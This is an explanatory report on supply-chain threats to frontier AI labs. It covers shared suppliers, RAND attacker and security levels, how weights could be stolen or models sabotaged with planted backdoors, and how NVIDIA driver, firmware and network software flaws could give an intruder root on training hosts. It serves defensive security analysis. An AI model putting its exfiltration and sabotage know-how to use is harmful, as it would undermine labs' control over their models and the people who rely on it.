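# Shared suppliers of the frontier AI labs: chips, clouds, frameworks and the risk of a common compromise

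## How can a supplier become a way into an AI lab?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. None of them makes everything it uses. A lab needs accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic), data centres to house them, and many layers of software that other companies and volunteers wrote. Most of these suppliers can put code, equipment or people close to the lab's systems. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker reaches the lab through a supplier's product, service or access, and may never have to attack the lab's own defences.

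Criminals and intelligence services were attacking banks, retailers and governments through their suppliers long before anyone worried about AI labs. The labs are unusual mainly in how much they keep in one place and who might want it.

### What a lab protects, and from whom

The most valuable single item a thief could take is a set of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from the US research institute, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief would pay only the running cost and could use the model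 without anyone monitoring it.

Training code and research know-how are also worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's sequel, that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief with the chips and engineers to apply a stolen training method can use it to improve every model they train afterwards, whereas a stolen weight file gives them one model that is ready to use. A training method is also far smaller than a weight file, and sometimes small enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

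A lab also has to protect the integrity of its models, meaning that nobody has secretly altered the weights or the code and data that produced them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard that drew on input from security staff at the labs, lists integrity as one of three aims, along with confidentiality (nobody copies the assets) and availability (the systems keep running).

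Thiergart and colleagues consider a state attacking a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab's models would be most valuable inside the lab, where they would speed up work on the next generation, so a rival government would have reason to acquire that capability or to stop the lab from having it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* names China and Russia as the likely adversaries and adds that sabotage could be aimed at military or infrastructure projects that rely on AI.

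In September 2026, three US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. It requires no break-in and yields an imitation, so the accusation is evidence that the labs' capabilities are in demand, but not that anyone has taken weights. The labs do seem to expect more serious attacks. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA.

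### Five routes through a supplier

A supplier can expose its customers in five ways, and each requires different repair work from the customer.

- The supplier ships a malicious update. A customer's machines accept an update because it carries the vendor's digital signature, which proves who released the file. It does not prove that the code was clean before the vendor signed it, so an intruder who gets in early enough has the vendor's signature for free. Russian intelligence did this to SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers had installed the altered updates before the operation came to light in December 2020.

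- Malicious code comes in while the customer builds its own software. Most modern programs consist largely of outside packages, which an automated build system fetches and often runs, on a machine that also holds credentials for other systems. A bad package can do its damage right there and never appear in the finished program. In March 2025 an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a small helper that thousands of projects used in their build systems, so that it printed those projects' secrets into their build logs.

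- An intruder uses the supplier's own standing access. Cloud operators, support desks and maintenance contractors need accounts on a customer's systems, or control of the machines underneath them, and an intruder who takes over such an account looks like the supplier going about its work. In 2013 thieves entered the network of the US retailer Target with a login that they had stolen from a refrigeration contractor.

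- A thief takes customer secrets that the supplier holds. Some services work only if the customer hands over passwords or access tokens, so that the service can fetch code or publish software on the customer's behalf. Whoever steals these can log in as the customer, and cutting off the supplier does not help, since the keys keep working until the customer replaces them. In January 2023 the build service CircleCI told all its customers to replace every secret they had stored with it.

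- An outsider exploits an innocent flaw. Here nobody has tampered with the supplier's product, which simply contains a mistake. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that researchers disclosed in 2014, let strangers read data out of the memory of a large part of the web's servers, and attackers had reportedly been using it for months by then.

A supplier can also be hostile from the start. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include front companies in their list of supply-chain attacks, and a front company can open any of these routes itself, without anyone having to break into it first.

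### A vulnerability is not yet a compromise

A vulnerability is a mistake that anyone may find, whereas a compromise means that someone already controls what the supplier ships or what it can access. People often report the two in the same tone, which causes a lot of confusion. RAND's list of attacks on AI systems has separate entries for discovering existing vulnerabilities in machine-learning software and for deliberately compromising its supply chain.

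A driver is software inside an operating system's privileged core that controls a device such as an accelerator. An attacker who knows of a serious flaw in a driver still has to reach a machine that runs it, and usually has to be running code there already. But if the attacker controls the driver's release process, the lab's own update procedure will carry the attacker's code to every machine that installs the new version, including machines that no outsider could have reached.

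Serious vulnerabilities are very common. RAND counted almost 30,000 with a severity score of 9 or more out of 10 in the decade before its report, and OpenSSL alone had 21 high-severity vulnerabilities in nine years. So a security bulletin about a critical flaw in a popular AI tool is a reason to install the fix, but is not in itself a sign that anyone has broken into a lab.

A vulnerability in a vendor's product and a compromise of the vendor itself call for conflicting responses. Defenders fix a vulnerability by installing the vendor's update quickly, but if the vendor has been compromised, installing the update may let the attacker in.

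Accidental flaws and deliberate compromises are not always easy to separate. An intruder can plant a flaw that looks like an honest mistake, and nobody may be able to tell the difference. Exploiting a vulnerability in a supplier's own systems is also a common first step towards compromising what it ships.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A breach of an AI lab through a supplier can be anything from a minor IT problem to the loss of the lab's best model, depending on how far the attacker gets.

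In the mildest outcome, the attacker gains a foothold on one employee's office laptop and can run code, read that person's files and perhaps steal a login. When RAND asked experts how feasible various attacks were, it told them to count an attack only if it brought the attacker closer to the model weights. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count. This seems like the right test, but it can be hard to apply during an incident, because a foothold that looks harmless sometimes leads to a serious breach. For example, RAND traces the breach of the password manager LastPass to an old flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer.

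Access to the weight environment, meaning the machines and networks that store or use unencrypted weights, is much more serious. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, divides an AI data centre into four zones, which roughly show where the weight environment lies. The computing zone contains the accelerators that train and run models, the storage zone keeps the data, the access zone connects users and outside networks, and the management zone is where administrators configure the other three. A lab can encrypt weights on a disk, but today's accelerators generally hold them unencrypted in memory while they compute, so the computing zone is inside the weight environment. The management zone is nearly part of it in practice, because someone who can reconfigure a machine can often get at whatever runs on it.

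An attacker who can read a frontier model's weights still has to copy terabytes of data out of the building. Copying two terabytes takes about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and about 185 days over one limited to 1 megabit per second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) bases its defence on this kind of delay, aiming to stretch a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. Thiergart and colleagues likewise want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclaves where weights are kept, so that the limit holds even if every other protection fails.

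Experts whom RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they barely hindered legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to that work. The limits also do little to protect training methods, which may fit in a few pages of text. But the distinction between access and theft still matters, because a lab that evicts an intruder from a cluster cannot recall what the intruder has already copied.

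Sabotage, the fourth outcome, does not fit neatly at the end of this sequence. A saboteur does not need to move terabytes of data out. Changing a little training code, slipping poisoned examples into the data or stopping a cluster at a bad moment may be enough, and a limit on outgoing traffic prevents none of these. Some sabotage may not require access to the weight environment if the lab itself brings the altered code or data inside.

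Sabotage can also stay hidden. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants backdoors in AI systems for use in wartime. The backdoors do not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so it has less reason to look for them.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

How much defence is enough depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind them. An OC1 operation is roughly the work of one amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 covers lone professionals, and OC3 covers criminal syndicates and company insiders. OC4 covers the routine operations of leading state agencies, each with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

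OC5 is RAND's term for the few operations that the most cyber-capable states treat as top priorities. Such an operation has the equivalent of 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, working on it for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It can also draw on the state's legal cover, its ability to intercept communications, and access it has built up over decades. A state that got inside a vendor ten years ago for an unrelated purpose can reuse that access when it becomes interested in an AI lab. RAND makes the more general point that, for such attackers, one more operation costs far less than developing the capability from scratch.

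Attackers other than states also go through suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts to rate the feasibility of different attacks. Software supply-chain attacks scored highly for every class of attacker, including amateurs, because so much AI development relies on open-source code that anyone can try to poison. The experts thought tampering with hardware would be much harder for the two weakest classes. These ratings are judgements about stealing research know-how, not counts of real incidents, but they fit what happened to tj-actions.

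Each class of attacker has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. RAND defines the first four as systems that "can likely thwart" the corresponding attackers, or most of them. SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most OC5 operations. RAND's sample design for SL5 keeps weights on a completely isolated network (except those in production use) and behind eight independent layers of security. It also sharply restricts who may supply hardware and software.

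The experts behind these levels disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's sample designs address the theft of weights, not integrity or availability, so a high score is only indirect evidence of protection from sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues address all three.

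In 2024 RAND judged that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and expected that a lab would need help from the national security community to get there. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) revises part of that judgement. It concludes that proven technology is now enough to build SL5 facilities for running finished models, if the operator accepts fixed software, little connectivity and tight limits on physical access. Training is harder to secure because researchers need to keep changing the code. Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029.

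The labs themselves are probably some way below that. Two people familiar with recent security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic put both companies at or just below SL3, according to a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026, relayed in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic disputes how the assessments have been characterised and says that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. But in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described state attackers with novel chains of unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and wrote that no frontier developer was yet secure enough against them.

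## Which suppliers do the frontier labs share?

Some frontier AI labs depend on NVIDIA, CUDA and PyTorch, but the common claim that all of them do is wrong about how Google DeepMind trains its models and only partly right about Anthropic. NVIDIA is the US company whose graphics processors (GPUs) train most large AI models. CUDA is its programming platform, through which most AI software uses those chips. PyTorch is a framework, a software library for building and training models.

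### The labs and their suppliers

The two tables below show who supplies six labs at each of seven layers. DeepSeek represents China because it has published more than most labs about how it trains its models. *Confirmed* means that the lab or its supplier has said so publicly, with the year given for statements made before 2025. *Reported* covers journalism, analysts' estimates and reasonable inference. *Unknown* means only that the table makes no claim, and the lab may well have addressed the matter publicly.

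| Lab | Accelerators | Clouds and data-centre operators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | NVIDIA (confirmed); AMD, Amazon Trainium, Cerebras and its own chip with Broadcom (confirmed, partly on order) | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave, Google, SoftBank (confirmed) |
| Anthropic | Amazon Trainium, Google TPU, NVIDIA (confirmed) | Amazon, Google, SpaceX (confirmed); Microsoft, CoreWeave, Fluidstack (reported) |
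| Google DeepMind | Google TPU (confirmed); NVIDIA elsewhere in Google (reported) | Google (confirmed); SpaceX, for Google as a whole (reported) |
| Meta | NVIDIA and its own MTIA chips (confirmed); AMD (reported) | Meta (confirmed); CoreWeave, Google, Oracle, Nebius (reported) |
| xAI | NVIDIA (confirmed) | SpaceX, its parent company (confirmed) |
| DeepSeek | NVIDIA (confirmed, 2024); Huawei (reported) | Its own cluster (confirmed, 2024); unknown since |

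OpenAI's row includes both chips it uses now and chips it has ordered. When OpenAI (2026) announced a $122 billion funding round in March, it said that NVIDIA GPUs still powered its training fleet and most of its inference (running finished models for users). Tom's Hardware describes an October 2025 agreement for 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, starting in the second half of 2026, and a term sheet with the chip designer Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of chips to OpenAI's own design. By comparison, OpenAI's entire fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI (2026) said in January that the 750 megawatts from Cerebras, which builds unusually large chips, are meant to make answers faster.

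Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium accelerators, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, with Amazon as its main cloud provider and training partner (Anthropic, 2026). According to StorageReview, it is adding up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another 5 from Google and Broadcom starting in 2027, $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and a $50 billion building programme with the data-centre company Fluidstack. Anthropic is also a customer of a direct rival, SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026. Their partnership gives Anthropic access to Colossus 1, a supercomputer with over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs (SpaceXAI, *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under their agreement, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

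The software half of the map is patchier.

| Lab | Framework | Job scheduling | Operating system | Code hosting and CI/CD | Outside services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PyTorch (confirmed, 2020) | Kubernetes (confirmed, 2021) | Linux (reported) | GitHub for public code (confirmed); private code unknown | UK AI Security Institute, METR: testing (confirmed) |
| Anthropic | XLA on TPUs (confirmed); the rest unknown | Kubernetes (reported) | Linux (reported) | GitHub for public code (confirmed); private code unknown | UK AI Security Institute: testing (confirmed) |
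| Google DeepMind | JAX (confirmed) | Google's own systems (confirmed) | Linux (confirmed) | Google's own; GitHub for public code (confirmed) | UK AI Security Institute: testing (confirmed) |
| Meta | PyTorch (confirmed) | Its own system, MAST (confirmed, 2024) | Linux (confirmed) | Meta's own; GitHub for public code (confirmed) | Scale AI: data labelling (reported) |
| xAI | JAX (confirmed, 2024) | Kubernetes (confirmed, 2023) | Linux (reported) | GitHub for public code (confirmed); private code unknown | Unknown |
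| DeepSeek | PyTorch, in its published code (confirmed) | Its own system (confirmed, 2024) | Linux (reported) | GitHub for public code (confirmed); private code unknown | Unknown |

A job scheduler decides which machines run each piece of work. Kubernetes, the best-known one here, is open-source software that began at Google. CI/CD systems automatically test, build and release software. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, offers both code hosting and CI/CD.

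Labs say much less about these layers than about chips, partly because chip deals impress investors. Several entries therefore rest on old statements and may be out of date, since a lab can change its framework in a couple of years. OpenAI announced its move to PyTorch in January 2020. xAI said that it had built its training system on JAX, Google's rival framework, when it released the Grok-1 model in March 2024. Google's entry is firmer because its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists both TPUs and JAX. Anthropic incidentally confirmed that it used XLA, the Google compiler that prepares programs for TPUs, when it traced some of Claude's faulty answers to an XLA bug in September 2025.

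Entries in the last column can change quickly. Scale AI, which pays people to label training data, used to work for several labs at once. In 2025 Meta spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in Scale's chief executive, and Google and OpenAI reportedly pulled back from Scale soon after.

Confidentiality clauses hide many supplier relationships, according to *AI Supply Chains* (Cen, 2025). Sarah Cen's team at Stanford, which is mapping these relationships from public records, also found that a company may describe the same relationship differently in a press release and in a filing with the US securities regulator. NVIDIA's annual report mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that accounts for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud providers. OpenAI describes itself with that phrase, so it is easy to identify, but few filings contain such clear clues.

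### Does every lab depend on NVIDIA, CUDA and PyTorch?

The answer depends on what counts as use, because a company can own thousands of NVIDIA GPUs and train its best model on other chips. The next table counts both kinds of use among the six labs and their parent companies. It counts a cloud as used for training only if a lab has said or clearly implied that it trains there.

| Supplier or product | Any use in the company | Frontier training |
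|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs | 6 | 5 (all but Google DeepMind) |
| Google TPUs | 2 (Google DeepMind, Anthropic) | 2 |
| Amazon Trainium | 2 (Anthropic; OpenAI by contract) | 1 (Anthropic) |
| AMD GPUs | 2 (Meta; OpenAI by contract) | None known |
| PyTorch | At least 4 | 3 (OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek) |
| JAX | At least 2 | 2 (Google DeepMind, xAI) |
| Google's data centres | 4 (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta) | 2 (Google DeepMind, Anthropic) |
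| CoreWeave | 3 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta) | Unknown |
| SpaceX's data centres | 3 (xAI, Anthropic, Google) | 1 (xAI) |
| Amazon's data centres | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 1 (Anthropic) |
| Microsoft's data centres | 2 (OpenAI, Anthropic) | 1 (OpenAI) |
| Oracle's data centres | 2 (OpenAI, Meta) | Unknown |

NVIDIA comes closest to supplying all the frontier labs. Even Google owned NVIDIA chips equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, around a quarter of its AI computing power, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, uses the H100, an NVIDIA GPU, as a common unit, so a chip with twice the arithmetic speed counts as two. But Google rents GPUs to cloud customers, and nothing public suggests that it trains Gemini on them. A flaw in NVIDIA's driver would be a problem for Google's cloud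 business but might not affect the machines that hold Gemini's weights during training.

Anthropic uses NVIDIA chips for serious work but doesn't depend on them in the way that OpenAI or xAI does. Epoch AI thinks Trainium probably made up about half of Anthropic's fleet by power consumption at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 35% to 70%, and NVIDIA chips and TPUs made up the rest. So Anthropic could presumably keep training without NVIDIA, though more slowly. Its exposure to NVIDIA has grown since 2025 ended, because all the GPUs in Colossus 1 are made by NVIDIA.

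A lab that trains on NVIDIA GPUs almost certainly has CUDA in its training cluster, but it may not use PyTorch, because JAX also runs on NVIDIA GPUs. If xAI still trains as it did in 2024, it shares CUDA with OpenAI and JAX with Google. The usual claim that labs share NVIDIA GPUs, CUDA and PyTorch holds for OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, which are half the labs in the table, and one of those three entries is from 2020.

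DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, also relies on NVIDIA chips. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 NVIDIA H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. In 2025 it reportedly tried to train a successor on Huawei's chips, then went back to NVIDIA. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the wider Chinese market, where domestic chips meet more than half of demand but NVIDIA still dominates the most demanding work.

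### Whose computers are they?

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the machines they use, while Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI get theirs mainly from parent companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too close to rank, since the range for Google DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million, nearly half the total. A cloud provider controls the physical machines and the systems that configure them, so for these two labs the choice of cloud is also a security decision.

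Until 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic had no cloud provider in common. OpenAI's contract made Microsoft its only provider and required all training and inference to run on Azure, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. Anthropic used Google and later added Amazon. Today Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, all have agreements with both labs. The labs came to share these providers as each reduced its reliance on any single one. This may well be a net gain for each lab's own safety, but an intruder inside one large cloud could now reach more frontier labs than in 2023.

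Several of these computing suppliers also compete with the labs they serve. Google DeepMind's parent supplies computing to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and xAI's parent supplies it to Anthropic and Google. Nothing suggests that either has misused its position as a supplier.

The labs' models also run on machines that the labs do not directly manage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their cloud customers, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure. Epoch AI estimates that these services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025, and that Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models may have been as large as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. It adds that the developer may lack operational control over these machines. Some of the cloud provider's equipment is therefore inside the weight environment, even if the lab never trains there.

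### What the market shares measure

*Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026) says that NVIDIA supplies about 60% of AI computing power. *英伟达，"护城河"遭围攻* ("NVIDIA's 'moat' under siege", Huxiu, 2026) puts its share of the AI accelerator market at about 90%.

Both figures could be right. Huxiu does not explain its figure, but numbers that high usually describe the chips that companies sell to one another. Google designs TPUs largely for its own data centres, so they barely appear in that market, though they do count towards total computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI also estimates that NVIDIA had sold over 13 million by then, or about 65% of that total, which is close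 to the lower figure.

The lower figure is more informative about the risk of a common compromise, because it includes the machines on which Gemini trains. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the unit is based on each chip's advertised speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which can differ from its speed in practice. The count also leaves out smaller chip designers, and the Trainium estimates are the least certain part. Neither percentage measures how many labs use NVIDIA, and even a supplier with 5% of the market could have a product in all six.

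NVIDIA's sales show how much of its hardware reaches labs through intermediaries. Its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter reported in November 2026. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) splits this into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-centre fleets, and $47.5 billion from everyone else, mainly frontier labs and "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave. Both figures are based on revenue, regardless of how the chips are used, so they include chips that Meta uses for advertising as well as chips that train frontier models.

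Ownership has become more concentrated as well. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rent abroad.

NVIDIA shipped more accelerators in China than Huawei did in the first half of 2026, 678,000 (34% of all units) against 572,000 (28%), according to figures from the market researcher IDC cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). But Huawei was already ahead in rated computing power by April 2026, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's worldwide output of computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of NVIDIA's.

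### Why so few suppliers?

NVIDIA released CUDA in 2007, and AI researchers have been writing code for it ever since. Moving to another chip means rewriting or at least retuning the code that most affects speed, then finding the new bugs. Anthropic's use of three kinds of chip shows that a lab can do this, but each extra platform brings its own compiler and its own faults, as the XLA bug illustrates. It therefore usually makes sense for a small team to stay with NVIDIA.

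Hiring reinforces the habit, because a new researcher who already knows PyTorch and NVIDIA GPUs is useful from the first week. There is little direct evidence on hiring, but research papers give some idea of what people learn on. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts which chips papers mention, and NVIDIA still dominates. Mentions of AMD nearly doubled in a year but reached only 472. Apple's chips had 998, probably because researchers run small models on their own Macs. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7%, although Google trains some of the world's best models on them. Experience with TPUs seems largely confined to Google and a few customers.

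Scarcity first favoured NVIDIA, because only a few factories can make advanced chips and NVIDIA had secured much of their capacity. SpaceX, in a filing quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned investors that servers and GPUs come from "a small number of qualified suppliers" and that it buys all its GPUs by individual purchase order, with no long-term contract. More recently, scarcity has driven labs to buy from whoever has machines. OpenAI had to stagger the launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 because it had run out of GPUs, and it renegotiated its contract with Microsoft within months. Anthropic's chief executive explained in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) that the company had planned for tenfold growth but was growing at a rate of eightyfold a year in early 2026, so it turned to SpaceX. A lab this short of computing power has limited leverage to demand special security terms.

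Building its own data centres would give a lab more control, but lenders are reluctant to risk the money needed on an unprofitable company. DIGITIMES reports that OpenAI shelved such plans when lenders balked. OpenAI then agreed with Oracle in July 2025 to develop 4.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity together and share the construction risk.

Suppliers have also become financiers. Amazon, NVIDIA and SoftBank were the anchor investors in OpenAI's funding round of March 2026, and Microsoft also took part, so four of OpenAI's suppliers are also its investors. NVIDIA's investment came with a commitment from OpenAI to use 2 gigawatts of NVIDIA's next systems for training and 3 for inference, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI also promised to use at least 2 gigawatts of Trainium. AMD offered OpenAI up to 160 million AMD shares, which OpenAI earns as it installs AMD's chips. Fortune (2025) describes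 investors' worry that such deals are "circular", with suppliers funding a customer that cannot yet afford what it has ordered. These ties also matter for security, because a lab that discovers a problem with a supplier cannot easily leave if that supplier is also a shareholder and the contract runs for eight years, as OpenAI's expanded agreement with Amazon does.

NVIDIA's high prices give every large customer a reason to design its own chips. Huxiu puts a top accelerator at about $30,000 and NVIDIA's profit margin at 75%. Google, Amazon and Meta already design their own chips, and OpenAI is following, but Huxiu notes that Google and Amazon remain among NVIDIA's main buyers.

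### Where overlap is nearly total, and where it is partial

All six labs use chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which produces NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's accelerators. Broadcom is shared almost as widely. It helps Google develop TPUs, which Anthropic also uses, and it is working with OpenAI and Meta on their own custom chips. A lab that switches from NVIDIA to a custom chip may therefore still share a supplier, Broadcom, with the same rivals.

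Linux is nearly universal too. The standard software for NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Trainium in data centres runs on it, whichever cloud is used. But the labs do not all run the same version with the same added packages, so tampering with one of those packages may affect only some labs.

The labs probably also share small open-source components, though nobody outside the labs can check. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) assembled a typical AI system from 48 open-source projects, including PyTorch. Those projects directly named 4,664 outside packages. Including the packages that those packages needed in turn, the total was 11,508, with about 392 million lines of code. No lab is known to run this exact collection, and Google and Meta have replaced large parts of it with their own software. But two labs could choose different frameworks, clouds and schedulers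 and still have thousands of these packages in common.

The six labs' suppliers overlap only partly on most of the layers that people argue about. NVIDIA supplies all six companies but not all six training clusters. The labs are split between PyTorch and JAX as frameworks. Three appear to use Kubernetes, and the other three have their own schedulers. No cloud serves all six labs. Google's serves four, the most of any, and no one has shown that DeepSeek uses any of the American clouds the others use. Google and Meta keep their private code on their own systems, but all six labs publish code on GitHub. Overlap in outside services is the hardest to assess, because the labs seldom disclose which contractors have accounts on their networks. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models from at least three of the labs, but a tester who sends questions to a finished model has far less access than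 a contractor with a network account.

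## How much control does NVIDIA's software have over a cluster?

Five of the six labs train on NVIDIA GPUs, which don't work without software that NVIDIA also supplies. Some of that software has only the permissions of the training job that calls it, but other parts have complete control of a machine, or of every GPU machine in a cluster. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips use none of this software.

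### From container to chip

A lab usually packages a training job as a container, which separates it from other jobs on the same machine (the host). The jobs still share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. The table starts at the job's container and goes down to the chip, then out to the network that connects the chips. Root is the Linux administrator account, which can do anything on the machine.

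| NVIDIA component | Where it runs | What an attacker who controlled it could do |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA libraries | Inside the job, with the job's rights | Read and change whatever the job can, including its weights |
| Container Toolkit | On the host, as root, while a container starts | Take over the host |
| GPU Operator | Across a Kubernetes cluster, as root on its GPU machines | Take over all of those machines |
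| Kernel driver | Inside the host's kernel | Take over the host and its GPUs |
| GPU firmware | On small processors inside the GPU | Read and change GPU memory, and possibly attack the host |
| Fabric Manager and UFM | On GPU machines, switches or management servers | Stop jobs, or remove barriers between groups of machines |

The CUDA libraries have the fewest rights, but a malicious one could still access the model's weights. A training job has to hold the weights in order to change them, so the library would not need to escape from the job.

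By default, a container cannot use a GPU. Just before the job starts, the Container Toolkit gives the container access to the device and to driver files from the host, which requires root. On a cluster that uses Kubernetes, the GPU Operator can install and update the driver, the toolkit and some monitoring tools on every GPU machine. A lab can also write its own tools for this, and a large one may well have done so.

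The driver passes the job's requests to the GPU and manages the GPU's memory. NVIDIA published the source code of the driver's Linux kernel part in 2022, and its newest data-centre GPUs work only with that open version. By then, NVIDIA had moved much of the driver's work into firmware, which remains closed. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on this firmware before running it. Outsiders can therefore inspect the Linux kernel part, but they largely have to trust the firmware and the CUDA libraries.

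A GPU can also read and write the host's memory directly, because going through the main processor would be too slow. Attacking the host through compromised GPU firmware is much harder if the operator has switched on the IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory each device can access.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs, so the network matters almost as much as the machines. NVLink connects the GPUs within a machine or rack, and NVIDIA's Fabric Manager configures its switches. NVIDIA's InfiniBand connects the machines to one another. UFM manages the InfiniBand network, deciding how data travels and which machines may communicate. In August 2026 NVIDIA fixed several flaws in UFM, according to Son (2026), in *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark*. One, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, could let someone who already had a login gain further rights.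 Another came from a cryptographic key that NVIDIA had written into the program. Son found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws.

An intruder who controlled UFM could halt a training run or reconnect parts of a cluster that the lab had separated, but this control would not by itself reveal any weights. Some large clusters do not use InfiniBand. xAI's Colossus, for example, uses Ethernet, although NVIDIA also makes much of its Ethernet equipment.

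### Why a driver flaw can give away the host

Linux does not isolate the kernel from its drivers, so driver code can normally read or overwrite any memory on the machine. The NVIDIA driver also has to accept requests from ordinary programs, which need it to reserve GPU memory and start calculations. If the driver fails to check a request properly, a program may be able to write to the kernel's memory. An attacker can often use that to change the kernel's record of the program's privileges and gain root access.

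Putting the program in a container does little to prevent this. All the containers on a host share one kernel, and a job cannot use the GPU unless it can send requests to the driver. An operator can block many other kinds of request, but must allow these.

Researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated an attack, GPUBreach, that lets a program without special privileges get from the GPU to the host. They flipped bits in the GPU's memory to corrupt the tables that determine which program may use which part of it. The program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory. According to The Hacker News, they then exploited memory bugs in NVIDIA's driver to get root on the host. They did this on GDDR6 memory, which is common in workstation cards. NVIDIA's training GPUs use HBM instead, so the bit-flipping may not work on them. But anyone who found another way to write to GPU memory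 could presumably exploit similar driver bugs.

A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than a container because it has its own kernel. If a cloud provider gives a virtual machine a whole GPU, the driver runs inside that virtual machine, and an attacker who exploits the driver still has to get past the hypervisor, which keeps virtual machines apart. Providers that split one GPU among several virtual machines need an extra NVIDIA program, the vGPU manager, which runs on the host alongside the hypervisor. A flaw in the vGPU manager can therefore let an attacker move from one customer's virtual machine to the host, and from there to other customers' virtual machines.

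### What confidential computing protects

An intruder who takes over a host can usually read the weights on its GPUs. A GPU normally keeps weights unencrypted in memory because it needs the actual numbers for its calculations and reads them at several terabytes per second. A single machine with eight of NVIDIA's H200 GPUs has about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold all of DeepSeek's V3, whose 671 billion parameters take up roughly one byte each. Labs spread larger models across more machines, so an intruder on one of those would get only part of the model.

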